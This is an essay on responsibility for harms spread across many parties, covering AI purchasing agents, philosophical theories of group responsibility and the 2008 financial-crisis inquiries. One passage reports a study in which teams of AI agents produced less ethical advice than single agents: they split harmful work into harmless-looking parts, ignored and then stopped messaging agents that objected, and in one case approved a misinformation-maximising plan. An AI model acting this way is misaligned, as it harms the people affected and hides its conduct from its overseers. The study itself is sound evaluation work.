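| Fulfilling obligations | The developer actually explains and helps |

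The philosopher David Enoch holds that in cases like the lorry driver's, a person is not responsible at first but has a duty to *become* responsible by taking on new obligations. Goetze replies that people who are closely entangled often have these obligations already and only need to carry them out. If a company refuses to take responsibility, Enoch's view implies that it has failed in its duty to take on obligations, while Goetze's implies that it may already owe the clinic an explanation and be failing to give it.

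Goetze argues that an entanglement is stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, so a parent owes more for a child's actions than a citizen does for a state's. This works less well for companies, because a developer that took pride in hospital software would seem to owe more than one that sold the same rule as a sideline, even though the clinic's patients suffered equally.

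Voluntary responsibility could ease Kiener's dilemma. It isn't unjust to hold a party answerable if it has volunteered, so the developer could volunteer to answer for all five agents, and the clinic wouldn't have to pursue each hospital. Critics of such proposals object that people can't create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener replies that the volunteer was already answerable and has only given others permission to hold them to it. But a party may have less reason to volunteer the more it has to explain. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh took six days to come forward, and did so anonymously.

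### From five hospitals to thousands of operators

Suppose a regulator announces that every hospital whose order contributes to a drug shortage will be fully responsible for it. Each of the five hospitals now has a reason to be careful, but it can't work out how much to order because it doesn't know who else is ordering or how much. If one cautiously orders 20 units while the rest order 30, the total is 140 and the clinic still goes short. If all five order 20, the total is 100, which leaves exactly the 80 units the clinic needs. If all five are afraid of being held responsible and order only 10, the clinic gets its 80 units, but another 50 sit in the warehouse while the hospitals run low.

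Floridi's cyclists did not have this difficulty, because they only had to count to three. If the platform showed a running total and a limit of 100 units, the hospitals would be in much the same position, and it would be fairer to expect each of them to hold back or negotiate with the others. Five hospitals that share a distributor could also complain to one another, as the cyclists do.

Holding every operator responsible without fault influences their conduct less when there are thousands of them. In a market where 5,000 operators use agents, there might be a 10% chance of a serious harm whatever any single operator does. If all of them will be fully responsible for that harm, a careful operator faces the same 10% risk of liability as a careless one. Each can reduce its own risk only by leaving the market, so the rule discourages participation more than carelessness. Floridi's remedies,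 such as additional responsibility for reckless members, would restore a reason to take care, but they require someone to judge each operator's conduct against a standard, which is a judgment of fault.

The threat of being held responsible is also weak if nobody can enforce it. If investigators have time to question only 50 of the 5,000 operators, chosen at random, each operator has a 1% chance of having to answer after a harm. Floridi argues that making more people responsible leads to more calls for caution, but this assumes that those people hear one another. These operators may never learn that their agents interacted. The agents may also deal with different counterparties every hour, so a list of the network's members would soon be out of date.

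The platform is better placed to make responsibility without fault useful. After a shortage, it could tell every operator whose agent took part what had happened to the clinic and what order size would have prevented the shortage. Operators could act on that message without admitting fault, and those who ignored it would have less of an excuse the next time.

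## Holding a group responsible as a group

Floridi's scheme makes every contributor answer separately, which becomes unmanageable when there are thousands of them. Courts often avoid this by holding a company responsible as a single party. Philosophers disagree about whether this is only a legal convenience or whether a group can really be responsible for a harm when none of its members is fully responsible.

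The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company running the ferry had very poor safety standards, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. In *Group Responsibility*, Christian List (2019) uses the case to argue that some groups can be responsible over and above their members. He contrasts the sinking with a stampede in a town centre, where an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians leaves people injured although nobody did anything wrong. No individual is responsible for the stampede, and the crowd is too loose a collection of people to be responsible as a group.

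List admits that wanting someone to blame doesn't prove that a group can deserve blame. He therefore needs a test for which groups can deserve it, one that a ferry company could pass but a crowd would not.

### What makes a group an agent

List developed such a test with Philip Pettit. By their definition, an agent has beliefs about the world, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with its beliefs. List accepts that even a thermostat meets this definition. Economists routinely explain a company's behaviour by treating it as one decision-maker that pursues profit. List argues that if social scientists cannot explain what companies do without treating them as agents, it is reasonable to conclude, at least provisionally, that companies are agents.

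An agent is fit to be held responsible if it also meets three further conditions:

- It can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and act on those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- It has enough freedom and control to make the choice.

Whether a company meets these conditions depends on how its founders and managers have organised it. Unlike a crowd, a hospital has a way to judge its own conduct if its staff can report safety concerns to a board and the board can stop a purchase because of them.

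### A decision that no member supports

List uses a voting paradox to argue that a group's judgement is not always what most of its members think. If it were, responsibility could always pass to the majority. His example is a court of three judges deciding a claim for breach of contract, but a hospital's purchasing committee could face the same problem.

Suppose the committee will remove the limit on its agent's orders only if the drug is in good supply, the agent reads stock levels reliably, and waiting for human approval would endanger patients.

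| Member | Good supply? | Agent reliable? | Approval too slow? | Remove the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition, but no member accepts all three. If the committee votes on the conditions and then applies its rule, it removes the limit against the wishes of every member. If it votes directly on the limit, it keeps the limit, but its decisions are inconsistent because it has accepted all three reasons for removing it. List reports the general result that a democratic group deciding several connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each and remain consistent.

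Suppose the committee removes the limit, the drug turns out to be scarce, and the agent's large order leaves a clinic short. Carla had expected the scarcity. Anna and Ben misjudged the supply, perhaps reasonably, but both wanted to keep the limit. The hospital made a decision that none of the three supported. List concludes that there is no general way to divide a group's responsibility among its members.

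The example is less convincing if the three members are sitting in one room, because they would notice that the rule had produced a result they all rejected and would be at fault for letting it stand. The argument is stronger for a large organisation in which one department assesses the supply, another tests the agent and a third decides how urgent the need is. Each may do its job reasonably without anyone asking whether the overall decision makes sense.

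### Strangers who fail to organise

The five hospitals in the shortage example have no committee, shared rule or common goal. On List's test, they are closer to the pedestrians than to the ferry company. Some philosophers still think that unorganised people can share responsibility for what they fail to do together.

Virginia Held made the best-known case for holding a group responsible as a group in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). In one of her examples, strangers in a subway car do nothing while one person attacks another. She argued that such a collection can be responsible for not acting if the right action would be "obvious to the reasonable person". CounterPunch's *Collective Responsibility and Our Moral Compass* (2021) applies Held's argument to passengers who did not intervene when someone attacked a woman on a train. The woman's need was obvious,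 the passengers could have helped without obvious danger, and none of them would have objected to the others helping.

In another of Held's examples, it isn't obvious what to do. Three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building and bleeding from the leg, but they can't decide what to do first or how to organise themselves. Held concluded that they are responsible for failing to form a group that could decide, although the man just needed one sensible person to take charge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* finds Held's conclusion puzzling, because it passes the blame to the three individuals and leaves none for the group.

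Held thought that if a random collection is responsible, each member is responsible to some degree. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, objects with a version of the subway case in which the attacker is too strong for any one passenger. One passenger calls the police and asks the others to help, but they all look away. That passenger has done everything anyone could ask, so it would be wrong to assign them any of the blame. Schmid proposes that the passengers failed as a group if they were jointly aware of what was happening, but that the blame then passes to those who refused to help.

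The hospitals lacked joint awareness. None of them knew that the others were ordering or that the clinic would go short, so they are not responsible for the first shortage under either Held's test or Schmid's. If the platform had shown everyone the total, and one hospital had proposed a cut that the other four ignored, those four would be in the same position as the passengers who looked away.

Stephanie Collins turns Held's idea into a duty that applies before any harm occurs. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties*, she argues that an individual cannot have a duty to do what only a group could do, because people only have duties they are able to fulfil. But an individual can have a duty to take steps towards forming a group that could act, and that group then has the duty to do so. A hospital that has learned of the shortage cannot fix the market by itself, but it can write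 to the other four and propose a shared limit.

Collins's later book, *Group Duties*, makes this duty depend on who else could help. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, members of a loose group must respond to one another, aiming to produce the outcome or form the group, provided no other group is better able to meet the need. If people are rescuing someone from drowning, for example, a poor swimmer might call the emergency services while others go into the water. The platform can limit orders better than the hospitals can, so the hospitals may have no duty to organise unless the platform fails to act.

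*Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that even an unorganised collection can itself have an obligation. It has one only if each member has a duty to be ready to do their part, and if the members' readiness would make success likely enough. Hospitals, for example, could become ready by setting their agents to accept a shared limit whenever the other hospitals' agents do.

### Taking part in a wrong

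Christopher Kutz holds that anyone who intentionally participates in a wrong that others commit is accountable for it in some form, even if that person's part made no difference to the outcome. The chapter *Complicitous Accountability* (Kutz, 2010) discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many crews took part that no single airman made a difference to the destruction. Kutz bases accountability on a "participatory intention", the intention to do one's part in something a group is doing.

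The airmen may still owe less than murderers do. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, thinks nobody should accuse them of homicide, but expects them, unlike someone who was in Iowa at the time, to feel regret, to examine their own conduct and perhaps to work for peace with Germany.

This principle does not apply to the hospitals as described, because each intended only to fill its own shelves. It would apply if they had agreed to buy early to get the drug before the clinic did. Each would then be accountable for the shortage, even though cancelling its own order would have changed nothing. An investigator who suspects complicity should therefore look for an agreement or a knowingly shared plan. Matching orders alone are poor evidence of either when all the agents follow the same rule.

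### Innocent members and guilty ones

Individualists reject group responsibility. Philosophie.ch's *Collective Action and Collective Responsibility* (2023) argues that responsibility requires the ability to act intentionally, which requires a mind, and that the idea of a collective mind is difficult if not impossible to defend. People can coordinate, but each action still belongs to an individual. List agrees that companies have no conscious experience but denies that an agent needs any, so the dispute is partly about what "agent" means. An individualist could still accept company fines as a useful legal device.

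The practical objection is more serious. Collective blame can fall on members who did nothing wrong and excuse those who did, a danger Thompson saw in blaming only the organisation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the US Navy, where officers sometimes cancel shore leave for all the enlisted sailors on a ship because several misbehaved. This damages morale and usually fails to achieve its purpose.

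List replies that blaming a company does not mean blaming everyone in it. A person's muscles contribute to what the person does, but nobody holds the muscles responsible. This reply does not address the burden that a penalty can place on blameless people. If a regulator fines a hospital, the hospital may have less money to treat its own patients, who had no part in the shortage. Ordering the hospital to change how it buys drugs would be easier to justify to them.

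His reply about guilty members is stronger. Group responsibility adds to individual responsibility and does not replace it, so an inquiry should still examine three kinds of role:

| Role | Who might have it in a hospital |
|---|---|
| Carrying out the group's decisions | The manager who runs the purchasing agent |
| Authorising them | The board that approved the agent |
| Designing the organisation | Whoever set up the committee's voting procedure |

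### A team of agents run by one firm

Suppose a consulting firm uses a dozen AI agents to write a plan for a client, and the plan harms people. The firm is already a group agent, with assets, managers and a legal identity, so there is no need to treat the agents as a separate responsible party. But the firm might argue that it chose a model with a good safety record and had no reason to expect that a team of agents running that model would cause harm.

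*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) weakens that excuse. The study compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks. In ten of these, based on real US enforcement cases, the agents advised a client whose business goals created a temptation to harm people, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, the agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

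With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams achieved the business goals better than single agents did but behaved less ethically. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' advice an average ethics score of 0.38, against 0.72 for single agents. Single agents also refused more tasks, which earned them high ethics scores, but about 78% of the gap in the automated grading remained after Shen and colleagues removed the refusals.

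The transcripts suggest that this happened partly because a managing agent divided the work into parts that each looked harmless, as can happen with departments in a large organisation. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue, did not consider who might be harmed. Some agents with broader roles objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

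A newer model reduced the problem on some tasks but not on all of them:

| Task | How far teams scored below single agents on ethics, Opus 4.1 | The same gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The gap was also large for Claude Sonnet 4, but Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini. Current models may behave differently. A firm therefore has to test the team of agents it uses, since tests of a single agent may not reveal what the team will do. It also cannot assume that adding reviewers will help, because simple forms of review did not close the gap.

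Copies of one model can also judge a moral dilemma differently together than alone. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate moral dilemmas on a scale from 1 to 7, either alone or after six rounds of discussion in groups of two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, such as pushing someone to their death to save five people, discussion multiplied the odds of a more approving rating by about 1.8. The effect was largest for Gemma 3, while GPT-4.1 showed it only in groups of three. Ratings of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person to save many, did not change significantly.

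A utilitarian might think the groups' judgements were better, so this is weaker evidence of unethical behaviour than the consulting experiment. But it shows that the firm cannot predict a team's judgement by asking one agent. The firm chose to use a team and can test the team before a client relies on it, so there is good reason to hold the firm responsible for what the team does.

### When software replaces the staff

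A firm that gives more and more of its work to AI agents may stop being a group that can deserve blame. David Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, argues that a company understands moral matters through its human members, and that present AI systems cannot provide this understanding. A mixed group can still deserve blame for an action, but only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing it about. He leaves open which roles they need to fill.

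Blaming only the humans would not always be enough, because each person's share of the blame may be very small and the humans may not form a group agent by themselves. Storrs-Fox compares them with a company's left-handed employees, who have no goals as a group and act together only as part of the company. He suggests that AI agents should, as far as possible, act only as members of groups that include both humans and AI, so that there is a group to hold responsible.

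Under this view, a firm could benefit from removing people from its most dangerous decisions, since it would then be harder to blame. The directors who removed them would still be at fault if they should have foreseen the danger, and the firm could still be legally liable. List's proposal would help to prevent this problem by giving powerful organisations a charter or operating licence only if they can show that they have procedures that make them fit to be held responsible. A regulator could use this condition to require firms to have a person with the time, information and authority to stop a harmful order.

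### A market of agents run by strangers

The five hospitals' agents don't belong to a single firm. But a market can behave so predictably that people say it wants something, and researchers have tried to work out when that description is accurate.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose a test based on prediction. They start with a detailed causal model that includes every agent, then build a simpler model that replaces several agents with one rational agent pursuing one goal. They then change the detailed model, for example by altering some members' preferences, and translate that change into the simpler model. If both models predict the same group behavior after every such change, the agents count as a collective agent.

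They tried an approximate version on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The simpler model treated each country *c* as one agent with the goal of maximising

*U*(*c*) = *A*(*c*)*q*(*c*) − *B*(*c*)*q*(*c*)² − *D*(*c*)*Q*²

Here *q*(*c*) is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *A*, *B* and *D* describe how much the country gains or loses from them. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and compared how well the simpler model predicted each country's pollution with a baseline forecast that ignored the change.

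| How each country decided | Error compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, a system of votes and charges that rewards honest voting | 95.0% lower |
| The median of the citizens' preferred levels | 88.6% lower |
| One citizen, chosen at random, decides | 9.3% higher |

The same citizens therefore behaved much like a single agent under two voting rules but not under the third. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, members that never adapt their behaviour to their surroundings can form a collective agent only in a trivial sense. If those conditions hold, the five purchasing agents do not form one, because each follows a fixed rule whatever the others do, though agents that learned to respond to one another might form one.

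Even if a market passed this test, that would not be enough to make it fit to be held responsible. A group must also be able to judge right and wrong, and the test shows only whether it pursues a goal. Few markets have any procedure for making moral judgments.

### Who would pay, explain and reform

Tomašev and colleagues suggest modelling liability for agent collectives on corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its individual employees. They recognise that this would require new legal and technical structures. No one would have to believe that the collective is conscious or has moral rights. List argues that companies have legal rights, such as the right to own property or make contracts, only because those rights serve people's interests. Lawmakers could apply the same reasoning to a collective of agents.

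The harder problem in holding a group responsible is practical. Holding a company liable in court can have an effect because the company owns assets and employs people who can answer questions and change its conduct.

| What the victim needs | A team run by one firm | A market of strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The firm's assets or insurance | Nothing, unless the operators have paid into a fund |
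| An explanation | Managers can consult the firm's records | Each operator knows only about its own agent |
| Reform | The firm can change or remove the agents | Each operator can change one agent, and the platform can change its own rules |

Tomašev and colleagues propose substitutes for assets and officers. Each agent would have an identity tied to a verified legal owner and would have to deposit a bond before taking on a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the harmed party or an insurance pool. This would help with a reckless agent. In the shortage example, however, none of the five orders was malicious or negligent, so every hospital would get its bond back and the clinic would receive nothing. Only a fund that pays for collective harms without a finding against a particular agent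 would cover the clinic's loss.

Legal personality could even leave victims worse off. If operators could assign their agents to a new legal entity with almost no money, a victim might win a case against the entity and collect nothing, while the operators kept their profits. A legislature that wanted to recognise agent collectives would therefore need to set conditions, much as List proposes for powerful organisations. It could require each collective to have enough money to meet likely claims, a named person who must answer questions, and the power to change how its member agents behave.

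The hospitals could meet such conditions without giving any software legal status. They could form a purchasing association with a common fund, a director and the authority to limit orders when stock runs low. Its members would need legal advice, though, because buyers who agree on quantities may break competition law.

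## What the investigations of the 2008 financial crisis established

The companies at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis had money to pay penalties, records of their decisions, and directors who could answer questions. A market of AI agents run by strangers would lack these. If investigators can assign responsibility for any diffuse harm, they should have been able to do so for the crisis. They found many specific wrongs, and some of their findings led to convictions. But they could not agree on what had caused the crisis, and US prosecutors charged none of the people whom the main US inquiry referred to them.

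About four million American families had lost their homes by January 2011, when the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, a panel that Congress set up in 2009, published its report. Bean (2016), in *Investigating the Financial Crisis*, cites estimates that the crisis cost the US economy $20 trillion.

### How risky loans spread

Before the crisis, a US lender could make a mortgage and soon sell it to a bank. The bank pooled many mortgages and sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which gave them the right to the borrowers' payments. Banks also repackaged these securities into collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. The banks paid rating agencies to grade each security, and a triple-A grade was supposed to mean that it was very safe. Investors could insure themselves against losses by buying credit default swaps, many of them from the insurance company AIG. Banks also sold "synthetic"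 CDOs, which were bets on other securities, so one bad mortgage could cause losses several times over.

The commission and, for the rating agencies, Thompson describe what the parties knew and what they gained.

| Party | What it knew | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage brokers | They were putting borrowers into costlier loans, often without disclosing their fees | Bigger fees from lenders |
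| Lenders | Executives at Countrywide recognised that many of its loans could have "catastrophic consequences" | Income from new loans, and buyers to take over the risk |
| Banks that packaged the loans | A significant share of the loans they sampled failed the lenders' standards or their own | Profits from selling the securities |
| Rating agencies | Some analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities | Fees, which made up almost half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse |
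| Investors | Often little more than the rating | High returns on securities that looked safe |
| AIG | Its senior managers did not understand the terms and risks of its swaps | Income from swaps, with no duty to hold reserves against them |
| Regulators | The Federal Reserve heard warnings about irresponsible lending from many quarters | No direct profit, though banks looked healthy and borrowing was cheap |

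Everyone in this chain believed they could quickly pass the risk to the next party. When borrowers stopped paying, a few large institutions turned out to hold much of the risk, and some had so little capital that a small fall in the value of their assets could ruin them.

Before the crisis, many people knew that something was wrong with their own part of the business, unlike the hospitals in the shortage example, but few saw the danger to the whole. According to the commission, senior officials did not recognise that a fall in house prices could threaten the financial system, and regulators thought that banks had spread their risks widely. Even if nobody could have foreseen the crisis, an investigator could therefore ask about the narrower outcomes that Thompson recommends, such as a bank's failure to tell investors about the loans it had sampled.

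### The US commission's powers and conclusions

On 20 May 2009, President Obama signed the law that created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, and Congress appointed its ten members that July, according to the St. Louis Fed. The law listed 22 topics for the members to examine in explaining the causes of the crisis. According to the commission's *Work of the Commission*, staff interviewed more than 700 witnesses and reviewed millions of pages of documents, and the members held 19 days of public hearings. The commission studied ten companies in detail, including Citigroup, AIG and Moody's. It could compel testimony by subpoena, but most companies and individuals cooperated voluntarily.

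The commission could make people explain themselves, but it could not punish them. If it found that someone might have broken the law, it had to refer them to the US attorney general or a state's attorney general, who would decide what to do.

Six of the ten members approved the main report. They concluded that the crisis was avoidable, and that its causes lay in what people had done and failed to do, "not of Mother Nature or computer models gone haywire". Their main findings were:

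- Regulators had powers that they chose not to use. The Federal Reserve could have set stricter standards for mortgages, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could have made investment banks hold more capital.
- Large financial companies took reckless risks, and their managers often did not understand them.
- Companies and households borrowed too much, and companies hid some of their debts from investors.
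- The government was unprepared and inconsistent. It rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, let Lehman Brothers fail, and then rescued AIG.
- Standards of accountability and ethics broke down, from mortgage brokers to chief executives.
- Poor lending standards, unregulated derivatives and inflated credit ratings all contributed significantly.

The majority denied that a few bad actors could have caused a crisis of this size, but also rejected the idea that "everyone is at fault". It placed special responsibility on public leaders, regulators and the chief executives of failed companies, because they had sought and accepted positions with serious obligations. That is a good reason to expect more of them. The majority's claim that Americans as a nation also had to accept responsibility for what they had permitted is weaker, because few voters could have known what was in a CDO and the nation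 had no procedure for approving one.

### Three ways to explain the crisis

The four members who voted against the report, all Republicans, wrote two dissents. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, praised the staff's investigation but thought the majority had described bad events instead of explaining the crisis. "When everything is important, nothing is," they wrote. They considered it too simple to blame housing policy, weak regulation or greed alone. They identified ten causes as essential, including a global credit bubble, the housing bubble, the conversion of bad mortgages into toxic securities, and the panic that followed.

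Wallison (2011), in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, argued that US housing policy was the decisive cause of the crisis, which would never have happened without it. He said the policy encouraged lenders to lower their standards so that more people could buy homes. By his count, this led to 27 million risky mortgages, half of all mortgages in the country. He pointed out that earlier US housing bubbles had not caused a financial crisis, and that some other countries had larger bubbles in the 2000s but suffered only small losses on housing. In his view, the American bubble was different because so many of its loans were bad.

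A table in *Dissent from the Majority Report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Wallison, 2011), a later conference presentation, attributes the risk on 19.2 million of these loans to federal agencies, government programmes, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that bought mortgages from lenders. Those 19.2 million made up 71% of the loans but only 59% of the money. The majority replied that Fannie and Freddie had followed Wall Street into risky lending, that borrowers defaulted much less often on the two companies' loans than on loans other companies had packaged, and that Fannie and Freddie's securities had largely kept their value. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, went further and called the research behind Wallison's figures false.

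Better data could settle only some of this disagreement, because the three groups had different ideas of what an explanation should do.

| Method | Who used it | Test for a cause | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the contributors | The majority | It was a failure that helped to bring about the crisis | A long list makes it hard to see what mattered most |
| Identify the essential causes | Hennessey and colleagues | The crisis cannot be explained without it | Broad causes such as a credit bubble may include no identifiable person |
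| Name one decisive cause | Wallison | The crisis would not have happened without it | Several causes can pass the test |

Wallison's test is the but-for test, which more than one cause can pass. If only four hospitals had each ordered 30 units, cancelling any one order would have saved the clinic's supply, so each hospital could accuse another of placing the decisive order. The majority similarly concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies, and its claim and Wallison's could both be true.

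The majority's list was also more selective than its critics suggested. The majority found that a law requiring banks to serve poorer neighbourhoods was not a significant factor, and that Fannie and Freddie contributed but were not a primary cause. It called low interest rates and plentiful capital "prerequisites" for the credit bubble, but reserved "principal causes" for the failure to control the excesses that followed. That distinction depends on what people should have done, as well as on what would have happened otherwise. Choosing a baseline for the hospitals' orders raises the same problem.

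Thompson criticises both sides for neglecting individual responsibility. The majority tried to identify responsible people and institutions but named too many, while the three-member dissent emphasised impersonal forces and paid less attention to the people who made decisions. He would use individual mistakes to find faults in an organisation's design. At the rating agencies, for instance, he thinks executives' ignorance was inexcusable, because some of their own analysts knew the ratings were too high. But an agency that gave honest ratings risked losing clients to a competitor, so replacing the executives would not have been enough. He favours having an independent board choose which agency rates each security.

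The choice of which cause to blame also had political consequences. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, a major reform of financial regulation, in 2010. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011) quote Wallison's view that the act was unnecessary and that the government should instead reduce its role in the mortgage market. That view follows naturally if housing policy was the decisive cause, but not if regulators failed to use their powers.

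### A narrower inquiry that reached agreement

Wallison also blamed the split on how the commission worked. He complained that its leaders gave members a list of hearings in December 2009, but that members did not discuss possible causes of the crisis until July 2010. Staff interviewed witnesses without telling most commissioners. Members received the complete report, almost 900 double-spaced pages, eight days before they had to vote on it. He may exaggerate how much a better process would have changed his mind, but it is hard for commissioners to agree on the causes of a crisis when someone else has chosen what to investigate.

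A Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin, a Democrat, and Tom Coburn, a Republican, investigated the same crisis and reached joint findings. Bean, its staff director and therefore not a neutral judge, attributes this partly to its methods. Staff from both parties read the documents and interviewed witnesses together, and they wrote their topics as factual questions, such as why rating agencies had given triple-A ratings to securities that included risky mortgages. They examined each question through a small number of cases:

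| Question | Case |
|---|---|
| Why did banks turn to high-risk mortgages? | Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in US history |
| Why did regulators not stop them? | The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated Washington Mutual |
| Why did risky securities get top ratings? | Moody's and Standard & Poor's |
| What part did investment banks play? | Goldman Sachs, and possibly one other bank |

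This was still a large investigation, with 150 interviews and more than 50 million pages of documents over more than two years. But the staff could agree on what Washington Mutual had done without deciding whether it mattered more than interest rates. The disadvantage is that four good case studies cannot show how much each kind of institution contributed to the crisis.

The subcommittee also struggled to get evidence from Goldman Sachs, which produced few documents until Levin's staff questioned its chief executive, Lloyd Blankfein, under oath for most of a day and said they planned to question its president next. A few days later, the firm began producing documents in large numbers.

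### From referrals to settlements

The public learned little about the commission's referrals until the National Archives released many of the commission's files in March 2016. Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff then went through thousands of the documents. Warren (2016), in *Warren Letter to DOJ IG*, counted 11 referrals to the Department of Justice, covering nine individuals and 14 corporations. None of these individuals or corporations had faced criminal prosecution. The nine individuals were senior executives or directors of Citigroup, AIG, Merrill Lynch or Fannie Mae.

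| Subject of the referral | Suspected wrong | Result for the individuals by September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, two executives and a senior director | The bank told investors that it had $13 billion at risk in subprime mortgages, but later disclosed $55 billion | One paid a $100,000 civil fine |
| AIG, two executives and its auditor | The company did not tell investors about adjustments that hid $5.9 billion in losses | None |
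| Merrill Lynch and two executives | The executives played down the bank's holdings of risky CDOs, which had grown from $7.2 billion to $32.2 billion | None |
| Fannie Mae and two executives | The company may have overstated its assets and earnings | One settled without admitting wrongdoing, and Fannie Mae paid the $100,000 |
| UBS and nine other companies | They did not tell investors how many of the loans failed their standards | The referral named no individuals |

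The commission thought prosecutors should investigate these suspicions, but they were not findings of guilt. The referrals drew more agreement than the commission's conclusions about the crisis. Wallison voted to refer the cases against UBS, Citigroup and AIG, and Thomas, who signed the other dissent, voted to refer Merrill Lynch. Commissioners who disagreed about the cause of the crisis could still agree that a particular statement to investors deserved investigation.

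The companies paid far more than the individuals did. The Department of Justice reached civil settlements of $13 billion with JPMorgan in 2013, $7 billion with Citigroup and $17 billion with Bank of America in 2014, and over $5 billion with Goldman Sachs in 2016. JPMorgan's settlement also covered Washington Mutual, which JPMorgan had taken over, and Bank of America had bought Merrill Lynch, so Warren counted five of the 14 corporations as having settled with the department. Other federal agencies reached settlements with some of the rest. Warren noted that the large settlements cost the companies less than it appeared, because they could sometimes deduct payments from their taxes or earn credit for other actions.

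Prosecutors did convict a few people outside the referrals. In 2011, a jury found Lee Farkas, chairman of the mortgage lender Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, guilty of fraud. Kareem Serageldin, a senior trader at Credit Suisse, pleaded guilty in 2013 to conspiring to hide losses on mortgage securities.

### Why prosecutors charged none of the nine

One possible explanation is that prosecutors could not prove a crime. Fraud under the main securities law requires intent or recklessness, and a statement can mislead investors without either. The commission's lawyers advised against referring Fannie Mae over its disclosures about risky loans, because they had no evidence that the company had been deliberately deceptive or reckless. The commissioners voted seven to one to refer it anyway. Another referral, about a Goldman Sachs security, relied on an investor's memory of a conversation. He recalled suggesting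 that the bank had taken advantage of stupid rating agencies, and a banker replying, "well, I wouldn't put it in those terms, exactly". A prosecutor might have been reluctant to present that evidence to a jury.

The AIG referral looks stronger. According to the commission's lawyers, the two executives knew about the problem, had the power to disclose it and took part in the call that misled investors. These claims closely match the usual conditions for blame. A court might have rejected the evidence, but the number of people involved was not the obstacle.

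Knowledge could also be too scattered for prosecutors to prove what any senior person knew. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Blankfein testified that he did not know "how important" triple-A ratings were, which Bean found hard to believe. At Citigroup, underwriter Richard Bowen found that 40% to 60% of the loan files his team sampled failed to meet requirements or lacked documents, and that the bank's mortgage division was not reporting the failure rate accurately.

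But Bowen testified that he had emailed the chief executive and other senior figures about the problem. If so, the information had reached people who could act on it, whether or not they read it. An executive who ignores such a warning may deserve blame for negligence, but a prosecutor can't prove fraud without evidence of what the executive knew. Scattered knowledge therefore protects executives more from criminal charges than from blame. Britain later tried to address this by giving named senior managers specific duties.

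The government may also have made too little effort. In 2014, the Department of Justice's inspector general found that the FBI had ranked mortgage fraud as the lowest criminal threat in its lowest category from 2009 to 2011. *Watchdog Calls Out DOJ For Mortgage Fraud Response* reports that the bureau received $196 million to investigate mortgage fraud in those years, but had fewer agents on such cases by 2011. The FBI did not rank some other frauds at all, which makes the ranking a little less damning than it sounds. The audit was also about mortgage fraud, while most of the nine individuals were suspected over what their companies had told investors.

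Warren called the department's record "abysmal" and asked its inspector general to investigate. On the same day, Warren (2016) asked the FBI director to release the bureau's files on the referrals. Those files could show which explanation fits each case. All three explanations may be partly right, since a prosecutor with few investigators will find it harder to prove what a busy executive knew.

### Iceland's commission and trials

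Iceland's three main banks, Landsbanki, Kaupthing and Glitnir, had grown to about ten times the size of the national economy before they collapsed within days of one another in October 2008. That December, parliament created the Special Investigation Commission, which reported in 2010. Its three members were a Supreme Court judge, the parliamentary ombudsman and an economist at Yale. They interviewed almost 150 people and had full access to records from the financial system.

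In April 2010, Iceland's commission named seven officials as grossly negligent: the prime minister, Geir Haarde; the ministers of finance and banking; the three governors of the central bank; and the head of the financial regulator. Its chairman said they had the information they needed but failed to act, "each pointing the finger at the next person", according to International Business Times. Iceland's three-member panel of experts may have agreed more easily than the ten political appointees on the US commission. The Icelandic commission made its accusations in public, so citizens could see whether anyone followed them up. The US commission kept its referrals secret, which protected people who might have been innocent but also hid for more than five years how little had come of them.

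Parliament then had to decide which ministers to prosecute. A parliamentary committee recommended charging four, but parliament voted to charge only Haarde. *The Case Against Leaders* (2021) describes the outcome of the six counts against him:

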